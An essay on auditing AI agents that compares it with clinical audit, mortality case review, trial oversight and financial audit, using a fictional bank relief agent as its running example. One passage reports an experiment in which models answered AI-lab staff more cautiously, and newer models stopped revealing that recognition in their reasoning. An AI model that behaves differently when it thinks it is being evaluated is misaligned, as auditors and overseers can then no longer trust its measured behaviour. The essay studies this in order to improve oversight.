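# Auditing AI agents with measurement, protocol review and expert judgement

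## What an audit is and what evidence it uses

In an audit, someone independent of the work being examined checks evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The word comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, which in Roman times meant an official examination of spoken accounts. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Auditors now also examine hospitals, food producers and airlines, and researchers and professional firms have recently begun to audit AI systems. Auditing AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, is the least settled part of that work.

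### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) clearly describes the parts of an audit. A criterion is a standard against which the auditor judges the evidence, such as a maximum error rate or a required check. Evidence is records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to a criterion and that someone else could verify. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with a criterion, which the work either meets or doesn't meet. The conclusion is the overall result, which the auditor reaches after considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit.

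Suppose a company requires two managers to approve any payment above £10,000. That rule is the criterion. The approval records for sixty such payments are the evidence, and the auditor finds that three have only one signature. The auditor's conclusion is about whether the company controls its payments adequately, and three in sixty isn't enough to settle that. The auditor will also want to know why the signatures are missing and what was paid out as a result. US government auditors include the cause and effect in the finding itself. *Audit Findings*, a Graduate School USA training text, divides a finding into criteria, condition (what the auditor saw), cause and effect.

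The sixty payments are a sample, as audit evidence generally is, because auditors have limited time and money. ISO therefore says that confidence in an audit's conclusions depends on how well the auditor sampled. It also says auditors should be independent of the activity they examine "wherever practicable", which allows a company to audit itself through a separate department. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that a product team's check of its own product is better called "evaluation" or "assurance".

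A benchmark, unlike an audit, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI models. If a model scores 94% on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the score comes with no standard for what is good enough for a particular job, and it doesn't separate clumsy replies from wrongful refusals in the missing 6%. Often the company that reports the score also built the model. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *AI auditing*. They count an independent assessment as an audit only if it has a named target, stated expectations and some aim of holding people accountable, and they excluded studies of fairness or safety in the abstract from their survey. A one-off test can prove that a system did something alarming once, but it can't show how often the system does so.

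Benchmark scores and single tests can serve as evidence in an audit if they test the thing being audited. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself, and found that many still treated the model's performance as the system's. One paper claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real melanomas it caught). In aerospace, by contrast, a system-level fault calls for a test at that level.

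### Agents and their traces

An AI agent is an AI model that is given instructions and tools and takes a series of actions to complete a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search function, a database query or a form that changes an account. The model reads a request, picks a tool, reads the output and picks again until it produces a result.

A trace is the record of one such run: what the agent read, the reasoning it wrote, the tools it used and what it produced. Anthropic also calls it a transcript or trajectory in its guidance on testing agents. OpenAI recommends grading traces because they show more about why an agent succeeded or failed than its final answers do. Auditors rarely have such a detailed record of human work, such as every screen a loan officer opened.

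Traces have limits as evidence, though. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things after the run. An agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so the auditor has to check the database too. The written reasoning also doesn't always include what influenced the result. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but varied who a model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but the researchers could no longer see this with newer models.

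### Four kinds of work, and one refused request

The bank in this example is fictional, as are its borrowers and all figures about them. It receives 40,000 requests a year from borrowers who want payment relief, such as a pause or smaller instalments, and an AI agent handles them. The agent reads the borrower's file, queries the bank's account systems, and then grants the request, refuses it or refers it to a person. A wrongful refusal can push a household into default. A wrongful grant costs the bank money and may only prolong the debt. An agent that referred every request would be pointless.

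Auditors could examine this agent in four ways. Measurement means counting or scoring outcomes to state a rate or a difference with its uncertainty. In protocol review, the auditor checks that someone set a sound procedure in advance and that people, or the agent, followed it. In expert assessment, people qualified in the work judge individual cases, usually with written guidance. Normative review means examining whether the criteria are the right ones and whether a measured result is acceptable.

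Suppose a borrower writes that her employer cut her hours last month and asks for six months of smaller instalments. The agent refuses, which is the correct answer under the bank's policy.

An auditor who scores the decision against the policy will mark it correct. Measurement can also include repeated runs. When the auditor runs the same request ten times, the agent refuses it seven times and refers it to a person three times. Nobody could have learned that from the original trace alone.

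Protocol review reveals a different problem. The bank's procedure requires the agent to check the borrower's other accounts for missed payments before any refusal, and the trace contains no such query. She has missed none, so the check would not have changed the answer and omitting it did not affect the score, but the check might have changed the answer for another borrower.

Then an officer who has spent years on hardship cases reads the message itself. Halfway down, the borrower mentions that she is buying groceries on a credit card and looking after a husband just out of hospital. The officer would have passed the case to a specialist colleague at once. Neither the policy nor the procedure covers this, so an agent could get the scored answer right, complete every check and still miss what an experienced officer would notice.

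The remaining problem is in the policy. It tests affordability using average income over the past twelve months, so a woman whose hours fell last month still appears financially comfortable. The agent applied the rule as written. The answer key for scoring and the officer's guidance contain the same rule, though the officer may well object to it. Whether twelve months is a defensible period for people whose income has just dropped is a question for normative review. So is the seven-to-three split, because someone has to decide whether a bank may let chance determine who gets to speak to a person.

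Disagreements like this occur in real evaluations. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy during a flight-booking task from a public benchmark. The run failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered the model's solution better for the user. An airline might disagree, and no scoring rule can settle whose view should count.

### Why agents are hard to audit

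Human staff are inconsistent too, but an auditor can make an agent repeat the same case and see how its results vary. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent that attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so for half of the tasks it could pass, a success in a single run was partly luck. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tests many agent configurations on four tasks and reports that 42% of the combinations of task and configuration finished in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

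Scores varied less in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems that includes three full runs of one agent under identical conditions. The agent's scores changed only modestly between runs, and the largest standard deviation, for the pass rate on the easy tasks, was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average can stay fairly stable even when individual tasks flip between pass and fail, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel over a large set of tasks. The bank's managers may care mostly about the average, but variation on individual tasks still matters to borrowers because each of them gets only one run.

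Agents also act in long chains, and Anthropic warns that their mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns. If the payment-relief agent takes twelve steps per request and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 0.99¹², or about 0.886, chance of completing a request with no wrong step. Roughly 4,500 of the 40,000 requests would then contain at least one wrong step. This number is only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent (an income figure misread at step two can spoil everything after it) and some are harmless.

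Two runs of an agent may reach the same correct answer through different sequences of actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of actions as separate from consistency of results, and measures it by comparing which actions the agent takes and in what order. According to the paper, varying sequences complicate compliance auditing. A reviewer with a checklist has to decide whether a check that came late, or in an unfamiliar form, still counts.

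The system also keeps changing. The bank may edit the agent's instructions, the supplier may replace the underlying model, or an account system may start returning dates in a new format. After any of these changes, the auditor's evidence describes an agent that the bank no longer runs. Krywko reports that frontier AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Companies that build on someone else's model don't control all of the changes. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. They also point to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The causes included control software that Boeing had updated and deployed without adequate review.

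### Technical, legal and ethical audits

Mökander sorts AI audits by the baseline the auditor uses. A technical audit uses a specification for properties such as accuracy, robustness or safety, and a legal audit uses the law. One team he cites examined how Facebook delivers advertisements and found breaches of political advertising rules. Ethics-based audits use voluntary principles, which cover what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an independent auditor to compare its use of AI with its own published principles.

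Mökander acknowledges that the boundaries between his three types of audit are blurry. Auditors usually need technical methods to gather evidence of legal compliance, and an unreliable or unlawful system will rarely pass as ethical. He divides audits by where the criterion comes from, whereas measurement, protocol review, expert assessment and normative review are methods that an auditor can use in any of the three types. In a legal audit of the bank's agent, the auditor might count refusals by age group and have a lawyer read the refusal letters. If the law permits the twelve-month average, though, the auditor could finish without asking whether it is fair. Mökander borrows two questions to explain this difference, "did we build the system right?" and "did we build the right system?" The second question was at issue in the backlash against Clearview AI, which took billions of photographs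 from social media without consent for its facial recognition product. People objected to what the company had built and how it had built it, whether or not the product worked.

In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. ISO's guidelines supply the general vocabulary, but ISO wrote them for management systems, so an auditor must still decide how many times to run an agent or what counts as a wrongful refusal. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standardised tools and metrics among the obstacles. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents, of which about two thirds proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and together they set out to assess 33 different qualities. Their search ended in late 2024, and practice may have changed since,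 but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), published in September, is still a survey of proposals. Six AI companies have voluntarily agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

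## How medicine combines measurement with case review

Medicine has had far longer to settle such details. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) traces clinical audit to Florence Nightingale, who kept meticulous records while nursing British soldiers in the Crimean War and used them to show that mortality had fallen from 40% to 2%. Half a century later, the American surgeon Ernest Codman reviewed his own patients' histories and published his mistakes under headings such as "Errors Due to Lack of Judgment". Hospitals still use both measurement and case review, and researchers have tested how well each works.

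### The clinical audit cycle

In a clinical audit, hospital staff set a standard, measure what they do, compare the two, change something and measure again. Research is meant to find the right treatment, and an audit checks whether staff are giving it properly. The standard can concern the structure of care (staff, equipment, written protocols), the process (what clinicians do) or the outcome (what happens to patients), a division that Avedis Donabedian proposed in 1966.

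*Improving surgical antibiotic prophylaxis in obstetric and gynaecological surgery* (Hajjar, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) describes a full audit cycle at a 900-bed hospital in Tunis. Surgical patients get antibiotics to prevent infection. For most operations, the drug should be stopped within 24 hours, because a longer course adds side effects and encourages resistance without clear benefit. The team took its standard from French national recommendations. In March 2024 an auditor checked 30 consecutive eligible operations and found that antibiotics had been stopped on time in three. The department had a written protocol, but it was undated and didn't clearly assign responsibility for prescribing.

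Over the next nine months the staff rewrote the protocol, made surgeons responsible for prescribing the drug and anaesthetists for giving it, held a training session and put up reminders. In late December the same auditor checked another 30 operations against the same criteria.

| Operations out of 30 | March 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Right antibiotic | 17 | 27 |
| Right first dose | 21 | 27 |
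| Allergy status on record | 20 | 30 |
| Right total duration | 3 | 16 |
| Antibiotics continued beyond 48 hours | 25 | 14 |
| Record shows drug given in the hour before incision | 21 | 14 |

Nearly everything improved, but recorded compliance with the timing of the first dose fell. The auditor had recorded timing as a plain yes or no, and "no" covered both a dose given at the wrong time and a record with a missing time. Hajjar and colleagues couldn't tell whether care had got worse or only the paperwork had. The fall might also have been chance, since each round covered only 30 operations. Noting the reason for each "no" would have separated mistimed doses from missing times, but it would not have ruled out chance.

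It is also hard to attribute the improvements to the audit, because the hospital had no comparison group and staff who knew about the audit may have behaved differently during it. The same limitations apply to a sepsis audit in Multan, Pakistan, where the share of patients who received all six recommended steps within an hour rose from 25% to 70% (Ali, Aizdee and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Compliance With the Sepsis Six Care Bundle*). Neither team tested whether fewer patients fell ill or died as a result.

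Randomised trials find much smaller gains. Cochrane, an international network that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, has reviewed trials in which researchers measured clinicians' performance and showed them the results. The 2026 edition of this review, *Audit and feedback*, includes 292 studies, with evidence up to June 2020. Of these, 177 compared audit and feedback with no audit and feedback on yes-or-no measures, such as whether a doctor prescribed the recommended drug. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so performance stayed the same or got worse on at least a quarter of the measures. A separate analysis that gave larger studies more weight found an average gain of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

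Gains were larger where initial performance was poor, which may explain some of the success in Tunis and Multan. They were also larger when clinicians saw their own results instead of their team's, compared themselves with top performers and received a specific plan for improvement. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, contrary to what the reviewers had expected. These patterns come mostly from comparing different trials, so they are weaker evidence than the average effect. The average is also imperfect evidence, because 39% of the studies had a high risk of bias and many combined feedback with training or reminders.

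A trial that Ivers and Foy describe shows why a control group is useful. In Chinese hospitals that trained doctors and reviewed their prescribing, the share of children with upper respiratory infections who got antibiotics fell from 82% to 40%. It also fell from 75% to 70% in the control hospitals, which carried on as usual, so a simple before-and-after audit would have overstated the programme's effect. Figures can also improve when care doesn't. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which endoscopists gamed their results to appear to meet their targets.

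### Reading the case records

An auditor who wants to know more than the indicators show can read the patients' records. In an explicit review, the reviewer works through a fixed checklist and marks each element of care as met or not met. In an implicit review, a clinician reads the whole record and judges how good the care was. *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) describes checklists as useful for large audits and clinical judgement as probably better at catching detail and nuance. Without any structure, though, clinicians tend to disagree with each other.

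British hospitals combine scores with written judgements in a method called the Structured Judgement Review. The National Mortality Case Record Review Programme's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016) divides a dead patient's hospital stay into phases, such as the first 24 hours, ongoing care, any procedure and end-of-life care. The reviewer writes an explicit judgement and gives a score for each phase, then for the care as a whole. The Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024) still includes the form.

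The written judgement lets colleagues challenge the score. One reviewer in the study by Hutchinson and colleagues gave a heart failure patient's care the lowest score, 1 out of 6, and wrote of a "pitiful dose" of the diuretic frusemide. A colleague who reads that comment can look up the dose and disagree, which the score alone would not allow. Forty doctors reviewed the records of 1,566 patients in 20 English hospitals, and the researchers then analysed the comments on the 119 who died. Of those comments, 83% were explicit judgements. Where the overall score was 1, reviewers made roughly one positive comment for every four negative ones; where it was 6, positive comments outnumbered negative ones by 21 to 1. The scores were therefore consistent with the comments, but the same doctor supplied both, so this doesn't show that either was right. At an earlier stage of the project, two or three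 doctors had scored the same records separately, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Full reviews take up senior doctors' time, so hospitals ration them. *Understanding the factors influencing implementation of a new national patient safety policy* examined five English hospital trusts (NHS bodies that each run one or more hospitals). In general, a senior clinician screened the records of every death, and another senior clinician, usually one who hadn't treated the patient, fully reviewed any that raised concerns. Unexpected deaths also got a full review. Under Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *Mortality structured judgement review tool*, a low overall score or a problem that probably caused harm leads to another review at a higher level.

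### How far reviewers agree that a death was preventable

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The estimate was based on studies in which doctors read records and decided whether better care would have prevented harm. In a 2001 *JAMA* paper, "Preventability is in the eye of the reviewer", Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested how much such a count depends on who reviews the records.

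*Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), a news account, describes a study by Hayward and Hofer in which hospital doctors carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. The doctors rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After adjusting for the variation between ratings and for how long each patient would have lived anyway, Hayward and Hofer estimated that with optimal care only 0.5% of the patients would have survived three months or more in good cognitive health.

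*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the same 383 reviews. The ratings varied widely, but real differences between the deaths accounted for only 23% of the variation. Another 17% came from some reviewers being generally harsher than others. The remaining 60% was unexplained, a mixture of doctors reacting differently to particular cases and doctors being inconsistent. In a separate set of 191 British deaths, real differences accounted for 27% of the variation.

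With reliability this low, a hospital would need to average about 12 independent reviews of a case to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold for deciding about an individual case. Averaging two reviews would give about 0.4. In a later systematic review, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) estimated that high-stakes decisions need 8 to 17 reviews per case.

Over many cases, harsh and lenient errors cancel out in an average rating, but not in a count of deaths above a threshold. Truly preventable deaths are rare, so there are many more cases just below the threshold that harsh reviewers could wrongly count than cases above it that lenient reviewers could miss. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the estimated noise, fewer than 1% of deaths in either country still counted as probably or definitely preventable.

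Lucian Leape, who had worked on one of the studies behind the Institute of Medicine's estimate, objected strongly to Hayward and Hofer's work. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, Leape (2001) pointed out that elderly veterans at seven hospitals don't represent American patients, and that the 6% amounted to seven people. The number of reviews per patient also varied, and 49 of the 111 deaths had only one. Doctors upset by the national figures might have been inclined to find fewer preventable deaths. But mainly, Leape thought the count was irrelevant, because hospitals investigate errors to protect future patients, regardless of how long the patient who died would otherwise have lived.

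Leape's objections to the sample undermine the 0.5% figure as a national estimate. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that newspapers had used the study to put the toll at 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. The objections do much less to restore confidence in a single reviewer's judgement, because the British data showed almost the same low reliability with different patients, hospitals and doctors.

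*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports good agreement among reviewers on whether something had gone wrong in a patient's care, but only fair agreement on whether it was preventable. To judge preventability, a reviewer has to imagine how the patient would have fared with different treatment, and knowing that the patient died makes the reviewer more likely to find fault. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest that hospitals stop estimating preventability and instead ask reviewers how good the care was.

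### Whether mortality ratios track avoidable deaths

A hospital's standardised mortality ratio is its number of deaths divided by the number expected, given factors such as its patients' ages and diagnoses, times 100. A ratio of 115 means 15% more deaths than expected. In 2013 an official review in England picked 14 hospital trusts for investigation because their ratios had been high for two years running. It also called for a study of whether a high ratio means more avoidable deaths.

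Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) carried out that study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*. They chose 34 trusts at random from across the range of ratios, and 100 deaths at random from each. Sixty-seven experienced doctors read the records at trusts they had no previous connection with. The doctors counted a death as avoidable if they thought it more likely than not that better care would have prevented it. If a death showed any sign of being avoidable, they discussed it with an expert reviewer.

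The doctors judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths avoidable, or 3.6% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 4.3%). In trusts whose mortality ratio was 10 points higher, the share of deaths judged avoidable was on average only 0.3 percentage points higher (interval −0.2 to 0.7). There may be no link at all, and any link is very unlikely to be as strong as the 1.4 percentage points the researchers designed the study to detect. A second official mortality ratio was no more closely linked to avoidable deaths.

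This is mostly because avoidable deaths are a small share of all deaths. Suppose 3.6 of every 100 deaths are avoidable at a hospital with a ratio of 100, and worse care doubles that number. The ratio rises to just under 104. Hospitals commonly differ by 10 points for other reasons, such as how thoroughly their staff record patients' other illnesses, so even a doubling of avoidable deaths could go unnoticed. The bank's overall refusal rate would have the same weakness if only a small share of refusals were wrong.

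The reviewers' figures were also imperfect. When two doctors separately reviewed the same 486 cases, their agreement beyond chance was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. Each trust's avoidable share was based on only 100 deaths, so it had a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way. The reviewers could easily have looked up a trust's ratio, but that would have tended to create a false link between the ratio and their findings, and there was still hardly any link.

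Reviewers' standards may also shift over time. They judged 5.2% of deaths avoidable in 2009 and 3.0% in 2012/13. An auditor who saw only these percentages might have reported that care had improved. It may have, but Hogan and colleagues list several other explanations, including sicker patients, a reworded question and a growing reluctance to criticise colleagues.

The researchers concluded that neither the ratio nor the judgement of one or two reviewers is suitable for comparing hospitals. The government was nevertheless planning to rank hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) called this unsuitable on statistical grounds in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*. England had 141 acute trusts, so each would have about 14 deaths reviewed. If 3.6% of those deaths were avoidable, there would be about one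 avoidable death for every two trusts. The 2019 systematic review estimated that telling hospitals apart would take 200 to 300 reviews at each one.

Both methods are still useful for narrower purposes. Mortality ratios can work for groups such as high-risk surgical patients, where death is common and the clinical data are good enough to adjust for how ill each patient was. Case reviews can reveal a specific fault, such as the frusemide dose, that staff can correct whether or not it caused a death.

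### Oversight of clinical trials

Clinical trials put patients at risk to learn something, so oversight has to begin before the first patient enrols and continue while results come in. The international standard is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) from ICH, a council in which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common rules. It sets out the responsibilities of investigators and of sponsors, the companies or institutions that run trials, according to *ICH Good Clinical Practice E6 (R3)* (2024), a summary from the European research network ECRIN. In the European Union, the principles and main annex took effect in July 2025, and a second annex will follow in January 2027, according to *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, a page from EMA, the EU's medicines regulator. The Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines*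 (2025) notes that the revision also puts more emphasis on preventing errors through trial design.

A trial's protocol sets out in advance who may take part, what treatment they get, which outcome will decide whether the treatment works, how many patients the trial needs and how statisticians will analyse the results. Without it, investigators could look through the data and pick whichever outcome came out best. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Investigators may amend the protocol, but they have to document the change and normally need approval first.

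An ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts. Its members are independent of the investigators and include people from outside science. They consider whether the likely benefits justify the risks and whether patients will understand what they are agreeing to. This review is normative, since a trial with a sound statistical plan can still place too great a burden on patients. The committee continues to review the trial while it runs.

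Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians and statisticians independent of the sponsor. The committee reviews the results as they accumulate, usually broken down by treatment group, while the investigators do not see them. It then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

Each time a committee checks the data, it has another chance to be misled by luck. If it tested a useless drug at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, it would see an apparent effect at least once about 14% of the time. Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary in advance, which requires much stronger evidence early on. With the commonly used O'Brien–Fleming boundary and a single interim look at the halfway point, the p-value has to be below about 0.005 to justify stopping early and below about 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall risk of a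 false positive at 5%.

The committee treats the boundary as a guide and can depart from it. Suppose the results for a heart drug cross the boundary halfway through the trial, but most patients have taken the drug for only six months and doctors expect to prescribe it for life. The committee may recommend continuing the trial to learn about long-term harm. It may also recommend stopping a trial whose results haven't crossed any boundary, because of an unexpected cluster of liver failures or because another trial has already answered the question. Since everyone agreed on the boundary beforehand, a committee that departs from it has to explain why.

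### What AI auditing mostly lacks

Hospitals usually know what happened to their patients, at least until discharge, but many agent tasks have no recorded outcome, or one that arrives too late to be useful. The bank may learn months later that a borrower it refused has defaulted, but it won't know whether smaller instalments would have saved her. Doctors face the same difficulty when they judge whether a death was preventable. The bank's auditor can at least rerun the agent's decision, but can't find out how the borrower would have fared under a different one.

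Clinical auditors can also draw on a shared professional standard. The Tunis team took its criteria from national medical societies, and doctors who disagree about a case have similar training and read the same guidelines. AI auditors still lack such a standard, though the gap is narrower for health care AI, where researchers have developed a procedure called the medical algorithmic audit.

In some countries, hospitals also have to keep measuring. Ivers and Foy report that Germany makes audits mandatory in 30 areas of inpatient care and publishes many of the results. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* describes how the UK health service funds continuing national audits of conditions such as stroke, cancer and diabetes. Companies that use AI agents rarely have a comparable duty, although an agent can change more in one software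 update than a hospital ward does in a year. These companies could also repeat their measurements much more easily. The bank could rerun its test cases the same afternoon, whereas the staff in Tunis needed nine months between rounds.

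## How finance combines calculation with professional judgement

Finance has a shared professional standard and a legal duty to submit to checks, both of which AI auditing lacks. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts, government examiners review banks, and in the United States a regulator also inspects the auditors. Much of this work starts from a calculation, but people have to choose many of the inputs and decide what the result means.

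### The audit risk model

An auditor of financial statements gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, which means an error or fraud serious enough to matter to someone relying on them. Nobody can check every transaction in a large company, so the opinion may be wrong. Auditors plan for this with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

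Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it.

Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. She cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%, and she thinks the company's controls would catch half of material misstatements, so control risk is 50%. Detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, so her own tests need at least a 90% chance of finding a material misstatement if there is one.

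The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but not change them, because they depend on the company. She can lower detection risk by testing more items, using stronger evidence (such as a bank's written confirmation instead of the company's own ledger) or assigning more experienced staff. If she decided that the controls were useless, control risk would be 100% and she could accept a detection risk of no more than 5%. If she put control risk at 20%, she could accept a detection risk of 25% and do much less testing.

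She therefore needs evidence for the 50%. The check described earlier, which found that three of sixty payment approvals had only one signature, is the kind of test an auditor would use. But no rule converts three missing signatures into a control risk of 50% or 70%, and many firms grade the risks as high, medium or low instead of giving percentages. An auditor who is short of time also has a reason to rate the controls generously.

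The formula also has mathematical weaknesses. It treats the risks as independent, although a company with complicated transactions may have weak controls for the same reason that it makes errors. The 5% is a planning figure, and it is easy to mistake for the chance that approved accounts are wrong. In the example, before the auditor starts testing, there is a 50% chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement. She would miss a misstatement in 5% of all cases and correctly find nothing in another 50%, assuming she raises no false alarms. If her tests find nothing, the chance that the accounts are still wrong is 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%.

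### When a small error is material

Auditors commonly begin with a percentage, such as 5% of profit before tax. For a company with a profit of $40 million, the threshold for errors in the accounts as a whole would be $2 million. Auditors then use a lower figure to plan the work on individual accounts, because three errors of $800,000 would each fall below the threshold but together exceed it.

In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, warned companies and auditors against relying on the percentage alone. Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 accepts 5% as a starting point but asks for a judgement based on all the circumstances. A small misstatement may be material if it:

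- hides a change in earnings or another trend
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss
- concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important
- affects whether the company complies with regulations
- affects whether it complies with a loan agreement or other contract
- increases managers' pay
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

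The staff also ask whether the item can be measured precisely or is an estimate, and if so how imprecise the estimate is.

Suppose the company with the $40 million profit recorded $600,000 of January's sales in December. The error is 1.5% of profit, well below the threshold. Without it, profit would have been $39.4 million, below the $39.5 million at which the chief executive's bonus starts. The date of a sale is a matter of fact, so the company can't attribute the error to honest uncertainty. An auditor who followed the bulletin would probably treat it as material. A $600,000 difference in a forecast of warranty claims might not be material if reasonable forecasts differed by several million dollars. The SEC staff also say that a deliberate misstatement may be material even when the amount is small.

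The bank's payment-relief agent could make errors of the same kind. A 1% rate of wrongful refusals might be tolerable if the errors were scattered and officers could easily reverse them, but not if they all affected borrowers who had just left hospital.

### Auditing an estimate

Many of the largest figures in a company's accounts are forecasts. A bank has to estimate how much it will lose on loans that borrowers are still repaying, and no invoice or receipt can show that the figure is right. US auditing standards allow the auditor to test the company's method, data and assumptions, make an independent estimate, look at what happened after the date of the accounts, or combine these approaches.

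If the bank expects to lose $30 million and the auditor's evidence supports any figure from $34 million to $42 million, she treats the $4 million between the bank's estimate and the low end of her range as a misstatement. An estimate of $34 million would not be a misstatement. She would still check the bank's other estimates, because managers who always choose the most flattering reasonable figure are probably biased, even though each choice is defensible. She can also compare last year's estimates with the bank's actual losses.

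Auditors often test estimates badly. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the most common serious failings US inspectors found at two large firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, included inadequate testing of estimates and of data or reports that the auditors had relied on.

### How well financial audits perform

Those inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. Each year they examine parts of selected audits by every large firm. They list the most serious failings in Part I.A of their report on the firm. A Part I.A deficiency means the inspectors believe the auditor issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms in August 2026, and Ho and Flook give the rates for three years of inspections.

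| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. Results elsewhere are worse. Inspectors found problems in 39% of all audits they inspected in 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025). The 2025 figure for audits of brokerage firms was 66% (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

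None of these figures is the share of audit opinions that were wrong. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) explains that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially misstated. An auditor who skips an important test may still approve accurate accounts, just as the bank's agent gave the right answer without checking the borrower's other accounts. Accounts may also be misstated when inspectors find no deficiency, because inspectors don't repeat the whole audit and may not review the area containing the misstatement.

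The rates also don't describe a firm's audits in general, because the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects for their risk and only some at random. If inspectors are good at finding the riskiest work, the rate for all audits should be lower. The Center for Audit Quality represents the audit profession and has an interest in saying that the results may not be comparable between firms or from year to year, but it is right. For example, Deloitte's 5% and KPMG's 13% come from three and eight deficient audits, so the difference could easily be chance.

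The fall in the Big Four's combined rate is unlikely to be due to chance. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the probability of a random drop that large at 1 in 14,000. That calculation can't show whether the audits got better, the inspectors chose easier ones or the inspectors became more lenient. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post gives two reasons for scepticism. A continuation of the recent trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings before publication. The PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, which would fit a round of successful challenges.

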